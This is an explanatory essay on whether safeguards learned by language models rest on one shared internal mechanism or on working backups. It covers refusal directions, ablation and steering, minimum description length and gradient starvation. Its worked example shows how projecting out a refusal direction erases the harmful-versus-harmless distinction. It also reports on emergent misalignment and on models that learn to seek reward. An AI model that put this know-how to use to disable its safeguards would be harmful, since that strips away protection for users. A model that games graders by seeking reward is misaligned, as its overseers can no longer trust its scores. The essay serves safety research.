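# Compression and single points of failure in neural networks: are learned safeguards concentrated or redundant?

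## What is the argument, and what counts as a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a part of a system whose loss disables something important because no other part takes over. Engineers look for such parts in spacecraft and data centres, and AI safety researchers now look for them in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A well-trained chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent or write a threatening letter, and it does not slip security holes into code it writes for customers. These seem to be separate safeguards, and each may have its own mechanism inside the network, or they may all depend on one internal distinction between acceptable and harmful. If they share that distinction, a small internal change could disable them all.

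One argument for the second possibility is that learned representations are economical. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of what is inside a network and how researchers intervene on it.

### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's error on a large set of examples. For a language model, the examples are texts, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

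The network computes its output through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, attention layers move information between the tokens of a text, and MLP layers process the information at each token with units called neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed as the model answers.

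Lindsey and colleagues describe neurons as typically serving many unrelated functions. Researchers think this is partly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. They therefore usually study directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a line in the space of activations, and it may involve every neuron in a layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call a "feature": a neuron, a direction, an entry in a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and a component of a circuit. It is clearer to reserve the word for the represented property itself (this request is harmful, this text is in French) and to treat a direction as one way a network may represent it.

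A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one function. Lindsey and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, that completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promote the answer "Austin". To check the tracing, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Ablation is removing or silencing a part to see which behaviour depends on it, and steering is adding a direction to the activations to see which behaviour it causes.

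A model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse through alignment training, which consists of fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of alignment training as making models helpful and harmless while keeping them sensitive to what the user intends, and refusal training as the part that enables them to decline. Refusal takes more than detecting harmful words. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but refuses to advertise cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Before it refuses, the network computes something like "this is harmful". It is an open question how many such computations there are and whether one could substitute for another.

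### A direction in two dimensions

A toy network with only two neurons at some layer produces a pair of numbers there for each prompt. If harmful prompts average (5, 5) and harmless prompts average (2, 1), subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, r = (3, 4), with length ‖r‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. Researchers commonly estimate a real model's refusal direction by the same subtraction, as Coalson and Hong describe in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), but with thousands of coordinates instead of two.

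How far an activation h reaches along r is its component:

component = ⟨h, r⟩ / ‖r‖

The brackets ⟨h, r⟩ mean: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the products. For the harmful average this gives (5×3 + 5×4) / 5 = 7. For the harmless average it gives (2×3 + 1×4) / 5 = 2. To project the direction out, one subtracts exactly that component:

h′ = h − (⟨h, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r

The harmful average becomes (5, 5) − (35/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average becomes (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4), which is also (0.8, −0.6). The two averages coincide, so a later layer that relied on the gap between them can no longer use it. Steering instead adds r to the harmless average, which gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). A harmless prompt then looks like a typical harmful one at this layer.

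Two details of the toy example carry over to real models. First, the distinction is spread across both neurons: silencing the first shrinks the gap between the averages along r from 5 to 3.2, and silencing the second instead shrinks it to 1.8. Second, the projection makes only the averages coincide. With thousands of coordinates, some particular kind of harmful request may still differ from harmless ones along another direction, and a backup, if the model has one, could use that direction.

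### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training favours compressed solutions. Among the settings of the weights that fit the examples about equally well, it tends to arrive at ones that represent the same regularities with less description, usually by reusing parts.
2. A compressed solution reuses one abstraction for many distinctions between good and bad: malware against ordinary code, harassment against criticism, fraud against salesmanship.
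3. That abstraction gates behaviour. Its value decides whether the model helps or declines, or more broadly whether it behaves well or badly.
4. Training keeps no independent backup.

Therefore one failure, in the shared abstraction or in the signal that carries it, can undo many safeguards at once.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 without premise 1. Premise 1 gives a reason to expect premises 2 and 4 to hold in models whose internals nobody has yet examined. If experiments found one shared gate with no backup, the danger would be real whatever had caused it. Finding working backups would rule out the danger, even if theories about compression predicted otherwise.

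The way harm features connect provides evidence for premise 2. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for particular dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in hacking, which feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. They suggest that a model learns separate categories of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them. Yet they found several dozen refusal features in loose groups, so the connections do not obviously converge on a single feature. There is also a pressure towards generality in misconduct. Fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field can produce broad misconduct, known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that this general solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one. *The AI Alignment Paradox* develops the worry that a cleanly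 shared distinction may also be easier to reverse.

Premise 3 is a separate claim from premise 2, though people often assume it follows. A network can represent harmfulness, even along a single direction, without that representation determining its behavior. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues similarly that an AI with a concept of goodness need not be driven by it. For refusal, though, there is direct evidence that an internal feature controls behavior. The 2024 forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* proposed a bottleneck in which many different harmful instructions lead to one refusal feature, and the model writes in a refusing mode once that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting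 it should induce refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported a direction with both effects in each of 13 open chat models. A follow-up post, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, interprets this as a staged mechanism in which the early-middle layers work out whether to refuse and the middle layers write the result into the activations, where later layers can use it.

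Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, give the clearest published case for premises 1 and 4 together. They took Phi-3-Mini, a small model whose activations have 3,072 coordinates, and reserved 16 of these as flags for five subjects: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first trained the model with the correct flags written into its activations, then trained it to produce the flags itself. The flags came to influence what the model wrote, even though the other 3,056 coordinates left ample room for its own representations of the same subjects. When Ye and Cui forced on the flags for dogs, animals and programming, the model answered a request for a funny story with one about a dog learning to code.

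The older representations had also weakened. Ye and Cui trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. Before the flags were added, the probes detected the five subjects with an average accuracy of 82.3%. Afterwards, using only the unreserved coordinates, they averaged 71.9%, while accuracy for finance, which had no flag, dropped by only 1.6 points. Ye and Cui conclude that once a feature is reliably available in one place, "maintaining a second copy is waste".

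That shows clearly that dependence can form without anyone intending it, but it supports premise 4 less firmly than the phrase suggests. Much of the older information was still there, at 71.9%. Ordinary alignment training also never supplies a perfect harmfulness flag at every layer, and a model given one is rather likely to rely on it. A second way of detecting harm is wasteful only if it duplicates the first. For example, a network might detect dangerous chemistry through both a general representation of harm and the detailed knowledge of poisons it needs to answer medical questions, and saving capacity would be no reason to delete either.

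### Defining the failure

SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, an entry in a storage-industry dictionary, defines the term as one component or path whose failure would make the system inoperable. This definition needs a small change for a safeguard in a language model, because the dangerous case is the one where the safeguard fails but the model keeps working. Zeroing a model's whole first layer would stop it from refusing, but this is not the dangerous case, because the model would also stop producing English.

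Let R(M) be the share of harmful requests that a model M refuses, let U(M) be its score on ordinary tasks, and let M−c be the same model with the part c disabled. The part c is a single point of failure for refusal if c is small, R(M−c) falls to roughly the level of a model with no safeguard, and U(M−c) stays close to U(M). The same test applies to any other safeguard, with its own measure in place of R. The argument's conclusion is the stronger claim that the same c passes this test for many safeguards. Whether c passes is a matter of degree and depends on the set of requests and how c is disabled. "Small" can refer to the number of dimensions or the number of neurons. A direction is only one dimension among thousands, but it may involve every neuron in the layer.

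Discussions of the subject tend to run together three properties that a part may have:

- It is shared if one variable serves many tasks.
- It is localised if few neurons or weights hold it.
- It is unbacked if nothing takes over when it fails.

Suppose an office block's alarms, sprinklers and door locks all run on one mains supply. The supply is shared, but it is not localised, because its wiring runs through every wall. It is unbacked if there is no generator in the basement, which can't be determined by studying the wiring upstairs.

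The argument requires that safeguards share a mechanism, because otherwise a failure would disable one safeguard and leave the rest intact. It also requires that there be no backup, because with one the failure would do no harm. The mechanism does not have to be localised. In the toy network, the distinction lay across both neurons, and a single subtraction still erased it. Showing that refusal draws on thousands of neurons therefore does not refute the argument, nor does finding it in a handful of weights prove it. Localisation bears on the narrower question of how much damage an edit to a few weights can do.

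### What independence is worth

Suppose three safeguards each fail on one harmful request in ten, and a request does harm only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same signal and always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the shared signal fails on one request in a hundred, and each safeguard also has independent failures that bring its total failure rate to one in ten. Each safeguard then fails independently on 1 in 11 of the remaining requests, and all three fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³, or about 0.0107. That is almost eleven times the 0.001 expected if all their failures were independent, even though the shared signal causes only a tenth of each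 safeguard's failures.

Refusal is less reliable if it needs three components to work in sequence than if it needs only one, because it fails whenever any of the three does. If each component fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability that refusal fails rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

| Three parts, each failing one time in ten | Chance that protection fails |
|---|---|
| Any one suffices, failures independent | 0.001 |
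| Any one suffices, a tenth of each part's failures shared | about 0.011 |
| Any one suffices, all read the same signal | 0.1 |
| All three must work, failures independent | 0.271 |

The last row shows how refusal can involve many features and still fail when one is removed, which is how Coalson and Hong describe current models. Several studies have found multiple refusal features, but removing one direction still disabled refusal in the four models Coalson and Hong tested, so they call any redundancy "not functional". They call such a safeguard fail-open, meaning that it permits harm when part of it breaks, whereas a fail-closed safeguard would still block the harm.

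NASA's *HR-31* requires space systems to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, with a note that redundancy alone does not meet the requirement's intent. Under unanticipated conditions, similar backups can fail along with the original, whereas dissimilar ones can be very effective. Two harm detectors in a neural network that learned from the same examples would be similar backups, and a strangely worded prompt might well get past both.

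These calculations all cover accidental failures. An attacker searches for requests that cause a failure, so the number of separate things the attacker must defeat matters more than how rarely each one fails by chance.

### What removing a part can show

To call part of a network a single point of failure is to claim that it is necessary, meaning that the safeguard does not work without it. Ablation tests necessity directly, but it does not show sufficiency, which would mean that the part can produce the behaviour by itself. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. The researchers set a tiny fraction of a model's weights to zero, a method they compare to lesion studies of the brain, and this greatly reduced the model's ability to produce harmful answers. But when they kept only those weights and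 zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, knowledge and the other abilities needed to write any answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, says that ablation suggests necessity only on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model. Steering strongly enough may also activate mechanisms that the model does not ordinarily use.

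Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that tracks whether the model recognises a name. Earlier researchers had found the feature, and steering with it made the model decline to answer. When Che and Li instead set the feature to values that it takes on natural inputs, the model's answers barely changed. A refusal direction that they tested for comparison did have effects at natural values, so the method can detect a real dependence.

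The same caution applies to ablation. In the toy network, projecting out r sets the component along r to 0, but harmless prompts have a component of 2. A behaviour might therefore break because the edit has produced activations unlike those the network normally has. A gentler test reduces the harmful prompt's component from 7 to 2, which changes its activation from (5, 5) to (2, 1), an ordinary harmless activation.

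An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may never have used the part, or it may have used it and had a backup. Che and Li point out that when several components carry the same information, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, and restoring one after an upstream disruption brings the behaviour back. When the behaviour requires all of the components, removing one breaks it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Researchers can therefore detect a backup only by disabling the suspected parts separately and then together. If refusal survives the loss of either of two parts but not the loss of both, each was a backup for the other, and premise 4 is false for that safeguard.

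## Does training favour compressed and shared representations?

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same examples, and premise 1 predicts which of them training will reach. The best evidence for it is simplicity bias, the well-documented tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complex ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) illustrates this bias with a network that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Most of the water birds have water behind them, so the network can score well using only the background, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

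Calling the background "simpler" than the bird requires a measure of simplicity. Theorists have several, including the learning coefficient, which depends on how freely the weights can vary without raising the error. Marty and colleagues use minimum description length, a measure from information theory, which makes premise 1 testable with numbers.

### Minimum description length

Suppose two people have the same set of photographs, but only one of them has the labels. She wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code she first sends a model that predicts labels from photographs, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the true labels from the model's predictions. A label to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, which is no better than having no model. At probability 0.9 it costs 0.15 bits, and at 0.99 only 0.014. The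 full cost of using a model m is

total bits = L(m) + Σ −log₂ m(y | x)

where L(m) is the number of bits that describe the model, m(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y of photograph x, and the sum runs over all the examples. The minimum description length principle selects the model with the smallest total. A table that memorises every label has a tiny second term and an enormous first one. A model that always guesses "water bird" has the opposite problem.

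The first term is a fixed price, while the second grows with the number of examples N. If c(m) is the average cost per label, the expected total is L(m) + N·c(m), which is a straight line when plotted against N. A simple model starts low and climbs steeply; a complex but more accurate model starts high and climbs slowly. They cross at

N* = (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (c(simple) − c(complex))

The simple model gives the shorter description until the amount of data reaches N*, after which the complex model does. On this account, enough data will overcome simplicity bias, provided that the complex model predicts better.

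Ordinary training never calculates L(m). It reduces the prediction error, which corresponds to the second term alone, sometimes with a small penalty on large weights. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether training still produces the networks that a good two-part code would favour.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. Each image could contain three clues to the answer.

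- The digit's shape determines the label, except where the researchers flipped some labels at random to make shape less reliable.
- Its colour depends on the label and on which of two "environments" the image comes from. In one, low digits are green and high digits red; in the other, the colours are reversed.
- A watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels at the right edge, comes from a bank of patterns belonging to one environment. It reveals the environment and so how to read the colour, but only to a network that has memorised the patterns.

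In one experiment, the researchers left out the watermark, flipped no labels and took three-quarters of the images from one environment. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always gave it but was harder to learn. The theory predicts that networks will switch from colour to shape as they get more examples. In a second experiment, the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Watermark and colour together predicted even the flipped labels, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. The theory predicts that these networks will switch from shape to watermark as they get more examples.

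To say where the switches should fall, the researchers needed a value of L(m) for each clue. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network, so they estimated it by prequential coding, which treats a model as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They trained a network on a small set and measured how badly it predicted the next block of examples. Then they added that block to the training set, trained a new network from scratch, and repeated this with larger and larger blocks. The description length is the total excess cost on the way to the finished model:

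L(m) ≈ Σ (cost of label i before training on it − cost of label i under the finished model)

To measure one clue at a time, they shuffled the others so that those carried no information. They also measured partly trained models, since a network might learn only the coarse outlines of the digits.

They also trained fresh networks on data sets of many sizes and identified which clue each one relied on by shuffling that clue among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations of the task. As predicted, networks switched to shape earlier when colour was noisier, and switched to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. The predictions were less accurate close to a switch. The theory predicts an abrupt change from one clue to another, because each candidate model used only one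 clue, but real networks used both during the transition.

This is good evidence that the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy determines which clue a network uses, at least for networks with two hidden layers and a yes-or-no task. It is weaker evidence for the version of premise 1 that the argument needs. Marty and colleagues measured simplicity by how fast a network of the same kind learns, so the experiment shows that networks first rely on what they can learn from few examples, and it accurately predicts when they will stop. They did not look inside the networks to check whether the simpler solution reused parts that the more complex one kept separate.

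### The price of ten harm detectors

The two-part code gives a reason to expect reuse. To use invented numbers, suppose a model must recognise ten kinds of harmful request, and a separate detector for each takes 1,000 bits to describe, or 10,000 bits in total. If the model instead has one shared feature for harm, which takes 1,500 bits, and ten links of 50 bits each to connect it to the ten kinds of request, it needs only 2,000 bits, a fifth as many.

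If both designs predict equally well, the shared one gives the shorter total description however much data there is. Separate detectors can give a shorter one only if they predict more accurately. Suppose they give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every example and the shared feature gives it 0.95. Encoding each label then takes 0.0145 bits with separate detectors and 0.0740 bits with the shared feature. The separate detectors save 0.0595 bits per example, so they make up for their extra 8,000 bits after 8,000 / 0.0595, or about 134,000 examples.

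| Examples (invented figures) | Total bits, shared feature | Total bits, ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,740 | 10,145 |
| 100,000 | 9,400 | 11,450 |
| 1,000,000 | 76,000 | 24,500 |

A network could also combine the two designs. Suppose the shared feature does as well as separate detectors on nine kinds of harm and falls short only on fraud. If adding a fraud detector saved half a bit on each fraudulent request, and a tenth of all examples were fraudulent, it would save an average of 0.05 bits per example and offset the 1,000 bits needed to describe it after 20,000 examples. So the theory predicts a shared feature for harm that gains exceptions one at a time, as the data justify them, rather than just one feature. A second detector that only repeated the first one's answers would never offset the bits needed to describe it, which is how premise 1 supports premise 4.

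The example also assumes that the model learns everything from scratch, whereas chatbots are pretrained before alignment training. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the extra bits needed for complex solutions, because the weights already encode much of the structure in the data. If pretraining has already taught the model separate categories of harm, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, alignment training need only add ten links, which take 500 bits, while building a new shared feature would take four times as many. If pretraining has also produced a general notion of harm, both designs need few extra bits. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, which we can't determine by counting bits.

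### Compression that spreads everything out

Compressing well is also different from having a few tidy internal parts. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that people look for compact principles partly because they have to demonstrate their understanding to others and teach it. Their example is Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A system trained only to predict has to do neither, so they expect it to reach "high predictive power coupled with illegible complexity". This expectation rests on argument rather than measurement, but one small network's solution fits the description.

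Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on 100 on/off inputs, with three on at a time. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, the network had to compute whether both inputs were on. Each network had a single layer of 1,000 neurons, too few to assign one to each pair, followed by a readout layer that combined the neurons' values. After training, every neuron contributed to every output, rather than the pairs being divided among small groups of neurons.

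Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, about 0.1 or about −0.25, in no discernible pattern. The neuron sums the weights of the inputs that are on, adds a small constant (0.05 here), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 on a only, B2 on b only, and C on neither.

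| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| off | on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the output the network has to produce. For another pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into four different groups, so the whole layer helps compute the answer for every pair. Any third input that is on adds noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it. Newgas calculates that this dense circuit makes smaller errors than the sparse ones theorists had designed by hand. The networks still used the dense circuit when they had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair.

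The result holds only when few inputs are on at once. When about ten of the 100 inputs were on together, training began to produce cruder solutions, some of which did little more than add the two inputs. Compression here means only that the circuit used few neurons. The readout layer could have any number of weights, so the circuit need not have a short description.

Even so, the toy network is an extreme case of sharing without localisation. Silencing one of its thousand neurons should barely affect any answer. Erasing the direction the readout layer uses to detect one pair would remove that pair's answer. It would also disturb some of the others, though perhaps only slightly, because 4,950 directions can't all be perpendicular in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

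It is uncertain how far large language models resemble this toy network. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that suggests they differ from it. Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. By his estimate, roughly nine in ten had a single main job, and only between 2% and 4% seemed to combine things at random. He also squeezed layers into a handful of neurons, and even then the neurons apparently remained readable instead of each taking on several unrelated concepts. Africa describes the conclusion as a working hypothesis and warns that the summary may contain mistakes. If Cammarata is right, safeguards could be easier to locate than the toy network suggests. It would still be uncertain whether they share a mechanism, because a neuron with one job may be one of hundreds that do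 it.

### Two networks, one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges premise 2 most directly. It proposes that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each active in its own context. A model might do arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics. The representation is entangled because those mechanisms interfere with unrelated ones, as when the neurons that change the hair colour in a picture also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which has one mechanism for each capability and no interference between them.

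Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting the output of one neuron inside the network at every pixel produces an image of everything that neuron does. Nobody could make a complete record like this for a neuron in a language model, because the model has too many possible inputs to list.

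One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm altered the network's weights, connections and types of neuron over generations, with no target image. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation, then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. The outputs match, but the images formed inside the two networks differ radically. The evolved network comes close to a unified factored representation, in which a single neuron can establish left-right symmetry and later neurons inherit it. The trained network produces the same picture through a disorderly patchwork. Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights to see how each picture changed, and found the evolved networks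 far better at varying one underlying concept of the picture at a time.

Picbreeder found a unified solution for the skull image. Gradient descent fitted the same image perfectly but did not find this solution. This refutes any version of premise 1 in which training reliably finds the most economical solution, but training could still have a weaker tendency towards economical solutions.

It is unclear how much this comparison implies for language models. It uses one kind of tiny network with an unusual mix of neuron types. The evolved skull also descends from many earlier pictures and could build on their structure, while gradient descent was given only the skull. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, which gives it more opportunities to benefit from reusing parts. Kumar and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis and allow that other ways of using gradient descent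 might produce much less fracture. They expect fracture to do the most damage where training examples are sparse. For a safeguard, that would mean strange requests that nobody thought to include in training.

If a model's sense of harm were fractured, premise 2 would be false for that model, and no single failure could undo all its safeguards. The model might still have no backups. Kumar and colleagues call the duplicated mechanisms redundant, but each one operates in its own context. If the mechanism for harassment fails, the one that recognises harm in requests for malware cannot replace it. Fracture limits how far a failure spreads, but it does not make any one safeguard harder to break. Entanglement adds the risk that repairing one part of the model will damage another.

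### Why varied training favours general strategies

Varied training could also lead to sharing, for a reason that has little to do with short descriptions. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during such training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

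An earlier toy model, in the forum post *Physics of RL*, shows how this can happen. Its example of a general strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about how to get a high score instead of simply doing the task. The alternative is a local skill, useful in one environment and nearly useless elsewhere. If the model reasons about reward with probability P, its expected score in an environment is

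P × (score when reward-seeking) + (1 − P) × (score when using the local skill)

Training raises P wherever reward-seeking scores better, and improves both skills through practice. Practice at a general strategy carries over between environments, which is mostly not true of a local skill.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. With a single environment, the general strategy and the local skill both get the whole training budget. Suppose the same budget is split equally among ten environments, and that 80% of the benefit of practising the general strategy in one environment carries over to each of the others, against 5% for a local skill. In any one environment, the general strategy then gets the equivalent of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the budget, while the local skill gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

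*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relation is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post lists the model's unrealistic assumptions, such as that every attempt is one of two kinds and that the benefits of practice add linearly. The conclusion also requires that reward-seeking score better on average to begin with and carry over at least as well as the local skills do. One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for acquiring skills. With such a penalty, a general strategy would gain from incurring less of it as well as from being practised more, and the toy model would be closer to the two-part code.

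Experiments on reward-seeking have so far given mixed results. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version what its grader liked and what some other authority liked. Versions from later stages sided more with the grader. In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

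Applying the idea to safeguards is an extrapolation, though a natural one. The rule "decline what would injure someone" scores well on requests about malware, poisons and harassment, while "decline to write exploit code" scores well only on malware requests. Varied alignment training should then strengthen the general rule faster. The breadth of emergent misalignment may reflect a similar advantage for general solutions. But a model can easily tell a question about poisons from a request for a threatening letter. According to the forum post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, the effect of mixing training objectives depends on how distinguishable the training environments are and how much pressure there is to share circuitry. One possible outcome is conditional policies, in which the model follows different rules in settings it can tell apart. Developers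 who train against each kind of harm in its own recognisable format may therefore get separate safeguards, even from a very varied training set.

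## Does training leave working backups?

According to premise 4, training keeps no independent backup, such as a second mechanism that would keep the model refusing malware requests if the first failed. Bit-counting and the arithmetic of training both give reasons to expect this. But one mathematical theory of simplicity supports the opposite conclusion, and when researchers remove parts of language models, they often find that the behaviour they are studying partly survives.

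### What a backup costs

Under minimum description length, a backup is worth including only if it saves more bits in encoding the labels than it takes to describe. To continue with invented numbers, suppose a second harm detector takes 1,500 bits to describe. The first detector is right about almost everything, but on one example in 10,000 it gives the correct label a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so encoding that label takes about ten bits. A backup that corrected all of these cases would save about ten bits on each, an average of 0.001 bits per example. The savings would equal the length of its description only after 1,500 / 0.001 = 1.5 million examples.

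The number of training examples needed to justify a backup depends heavily on how often the first detector fails. At one failure in a hundred, it would be 15,000. The number would also be lower if pretraining had already built the second detector. Alignment training would then only have to add a 50-bit link to refusal, which would take 50,000 examples. But no amount of data will justify protection against a failure that never occurs in training, and ordinary training never removes any part of the network.

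Alignment data sets can be too small to reliably include rare failures. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, fine-tuned small reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. If the first detector fails once in 10,000 examples, a set of that size has about a one in ten chance of including a failure. Commercial developers probably use many more prompts, but they would need a great many more for such rare failures to affect training much.

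### How one cue starves another

Training follows the slope of the error instead of counting bits, and this slope gives a separate reason to expect no backup.

Suppose a network outputs a positive number for harmful requests and a negative one for harmless requests. Let the margin m be the size of the output, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The standard logistic loss and its slope are

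loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

slope = −1 / (1 + e^m)

The size of the slope equals the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. Every weight's learning signal is multiplied by this probability, whichever cue the weight responds to.

| Margin | Probability of the right answer | Size of the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
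| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The signal approaches its upper limit of 1 when the network is confidently wrong. Once one cue has produced a margin of 5, the signal for any second cue is about 0.7% of that limit, even if the network has learned nothing about that cue.

How much this matters depends on how unequal the cues are. The simplest example is a network that multiplies each of two cues by a weight and adds the results, with both weights starting at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so a cue's contribution to the margin is proportional to the square of its strength. If the first cue is three times as strong as the second, it contributes nine times as much.

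| Strength of first cue (second = 1) | Margin from first cue | Margin from second cue | Probability of the right answer if the first cue disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 51% |

When two cues are equally strong, training leaves a good backup even without being designed to. If one cue is three times as strong as the other, the weaker cue alone is not much better than chance. Further training would hardly help, because the total margin would have to reach 50 for the weaker cue to reach a margin of 5 by itself, and that would take more than 10¹⁹ times as long as reaching a total margin of 5.

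*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a similar effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues later defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Under their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. The proof assumes a yes-or-no task and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

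They also produced the effect in an ordinary small network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer did not change this, nor did several standard methods for preventing overfitting. A penalty on large outputs did, because it stops the margin from growing, so the network keeps receiving a training signal for the vertical coordinate.

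### Refusals that are all alike

Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to refusal, in what they describe as a heuristic analysis. The approved answers to harmful requests are nearly all the same short refusal, which a model can produce whenever a request contains a word such as "exploit". Once it does so reliably, the error is close to zero, leaving almost no training signal for learning to work out what the user intends. In mathematics, by contrast, correct answers differ from problem to problem, so no superficial cue can account for them, and the error persists until the model learns something deeper.

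In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, four in these experiments, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all four answers are refusals with the same score, every difference is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. During one training run, Liu and colleagues saw refusals depend first on the formatting around the request and then, from about step 40, on sensitive vocabulary. After about step 100, the score levelled off near its maximum and the learning signal collapsed.

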